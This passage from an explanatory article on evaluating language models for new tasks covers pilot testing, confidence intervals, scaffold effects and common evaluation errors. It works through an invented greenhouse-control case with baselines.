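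The score for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 to 0.81 on new tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to a lack of questions hard enough to challenge strong models. This is probably a bigger problem for the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger than o1.

The scales cover only text, leave out robotics and cover navigation incompletely. The classifier also averages over its training questions, so if a task combines demands that never occurred together in those questions, the prediction comes from questions that share only some of those demands.

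### Running a pilot

In a pilot, the evaluator fixes the prompt, the tools and the definition of success, tests the model on a random sample of the cases it would face, and counts the successes. This method doesn't require the new task to resemble any earlier one, but the result applies only to the kinds of conditions in the sample.

Random sampling is a sensible default for choosing trials when a model may differ from earlier ones. Researchers have devised many ways to choose more informative trials, such as *Scales++* (2025), which uses the demand ratings. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) chose questions using weaker models' results, then tested the choices on the strongest 30% of models. Random sampling beat every method but one and was statistically close to that one. A single random sample can still give a misleading estimate, and *Random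 Is Almost Enough?* (2026) describes random sampling as often strong but unstable.

Repeating a pilot can also change the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 of 15 retail tasks, then 13 of the same 15 in a rerun with identical settings.

Sometimes the outcomes take months to arrive, as when a model predicts which borrowers will default. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) looked for earlier signs of success on tabular data. The best sign was the spread of the model's risk estimates. A model that gives nearly everyone the same risk probably can't tell the cases apart. The model's performance on a different column of the same table, where the answers were already known, was a poor guide, so a task that looks similar to the real one may be a bad substitute for it.

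### An invented case: controlling a greenhouse

In a hypothetical case, a grower wants a language model to control the climate in a new kind of greenhouse. Every ten minutes, the model receives the temperature, humidity and weather forecast, and sets the vents, heating and shade screens. The manufacturer supplies a simulator, and each trial is one simulated day. A trial succeeds if the temperature stays within 2 degrees of the target for at least 95% of the day.

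The developer says it trained the model on web text and code, then used reinforcement learning on computer tasks. The web text and code almost certainly include greenhouse manuals and thermostat programs, so the model may benefit from knowing the domain. The simulator is newer than the training data, so the model can't have trained on it, but the developer doesn't say whether the model trained on similar ones.

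The grower has no results from other models to extrapolate from, and the demand scales were not designed for continuous control, so the grower runs a pilot with two baselines. The naive baseline repeats the previous day's settings. The task-trained baseline is a standard feedback controller that an engineer tunes on 60 days of records. The grower notes the number of days because a controller tuned on a longer record might overtake the language model.

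A day counts as familiar if the weather stays within the range recorded over the same 60 days and the equipment works, and as unseen if it is hotter than any of those days or a vent jams. The grower draws ten days of each kind at random and runs all three methods on them.

| Successes | Familiar (10 days) | Unseen (10 days) | All (20 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous day's settings | 6 | 1 | 7 |
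| Tuned controller | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Language model | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The language model succeeded on 12 of 20 days, or 60%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. With $\hat{p} = 0.6$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$
\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}
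= \frac{0.696 \pm 0.235}{1.192}
$$

which runs from 39% to 78%. A simpler formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives a similar answer here but fails at the extremes. After 20 successes in 20 it would put the true rate at exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

The pilot is enough to reject this setup if the grower needs a 90% success rate on such a mix of days. A system that good would succeed on 12 or fewer days in only about 1 pilot in 2,400. But the grower can't conclude that the model succeeds more often than it fails, because a system with a 50% success rate would succeed on 12 or more days in a quarter of pilots. The grower would need roughly 90 trials to narrow the interval to about 10 percentage points either side.

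The 60% also depends on the mix of days. If only one real day in twenty has unseen conditions, the estimated success rate rises to about 78% (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40%). The gap between familiar and unseen days is also uncertain. If the conditions made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 and 4 successes would occur about 17% of the time. The intervals overlap widely, at 49–94% for familiar days and 17–69% for unseen days.

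The grower should compare the methods on the days when only one of them succeeded. Suppose the controller alone succeeded on five days and the language model alone on two. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The pilot therefore doesn't establish that the controller is better, but it also gives the grower no reason to replace the controller.

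### When a pilot fails

A poor pilot result may come from the setup as well as the model. The software around a model, often called a scaffold or harness, determines what information the model receives, which tools it can use and when it has to stop. In the robot tests, changes to this software raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 20 points.

Such changes have also had large effects in software engineering. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6% with different scaffolds. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 varied less in the same survey, from 76.8% to 80.9%, but high scores leave less room for improvement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

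The scaffold's effect isn't always large. In October 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models with three scaffolds on all 642 of its tasks and found that the scaffold mainly affected the cost. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another. Small pilots can also exaggerate the effect. In the retail tests, changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's result by 4 tasks out of 15, but rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same setup changed its result by 2.

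Developers have refined programming scaffolds for years, but the greenhouse prompt is a first attempt, so it may have more room for improvement. The grower should start by reading the records of the eight failed days. Suppose that on five of them the model opened the vents and, when the temperature reading hadn't changed after ten minutes, opened them further and overcooled the greenhouse. If the prompt didn't include the model's earlier actions, nothing in it would have indicated that the first change was still taking effect. Some failures may have nothing to do with the model's decisions. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 13 trials failed because the grader and the model used different versions of a program.

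The grower could add a record of past actions and a tool that estimates the temperature an hour ahead, then test the new setup on 20 fresh days. Success on 17 of them would be encouraging, but a gap that large between two pilots would occur about 16% of the time even if the changes had done nothing, so the grower would need more trials to tell whether they helped.

Fresh days matter because picking the best of several prompts inflates the chosen prompt's score. If five prompts each had a true success rate of 60% and the grower tried each on a different set of 20 days, the highest-scoring one would succeed on 14 or 15 days on average.

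How to interpret a low score depends on the decision. The grower needs to know how well the setup that will run the greenhouse performs, which the pilot estimates directly. For someone asking whether a model could ever do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, the score is closer to a lower bound. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a case where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a software benchmark after little effort to improve its performance and 62.2% after more.

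### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating from benchmarks unlike the task | Different prediction methods give very different scores |
| Reading too much into a small pilot | A rerun with the same settings changes the result by several trials |
| Testing only familiar conditions | Success drops on the first unusual days |
| Choosing a prompt and scoring it on the same trials | The score falls on fresh trials |
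| Blaming the model for a faulty setup | Many failures share an error message or missing piece of information |
| Leaving out a naive baseline | A trivial rule, when someone finally tries it, passes most of the same trials |
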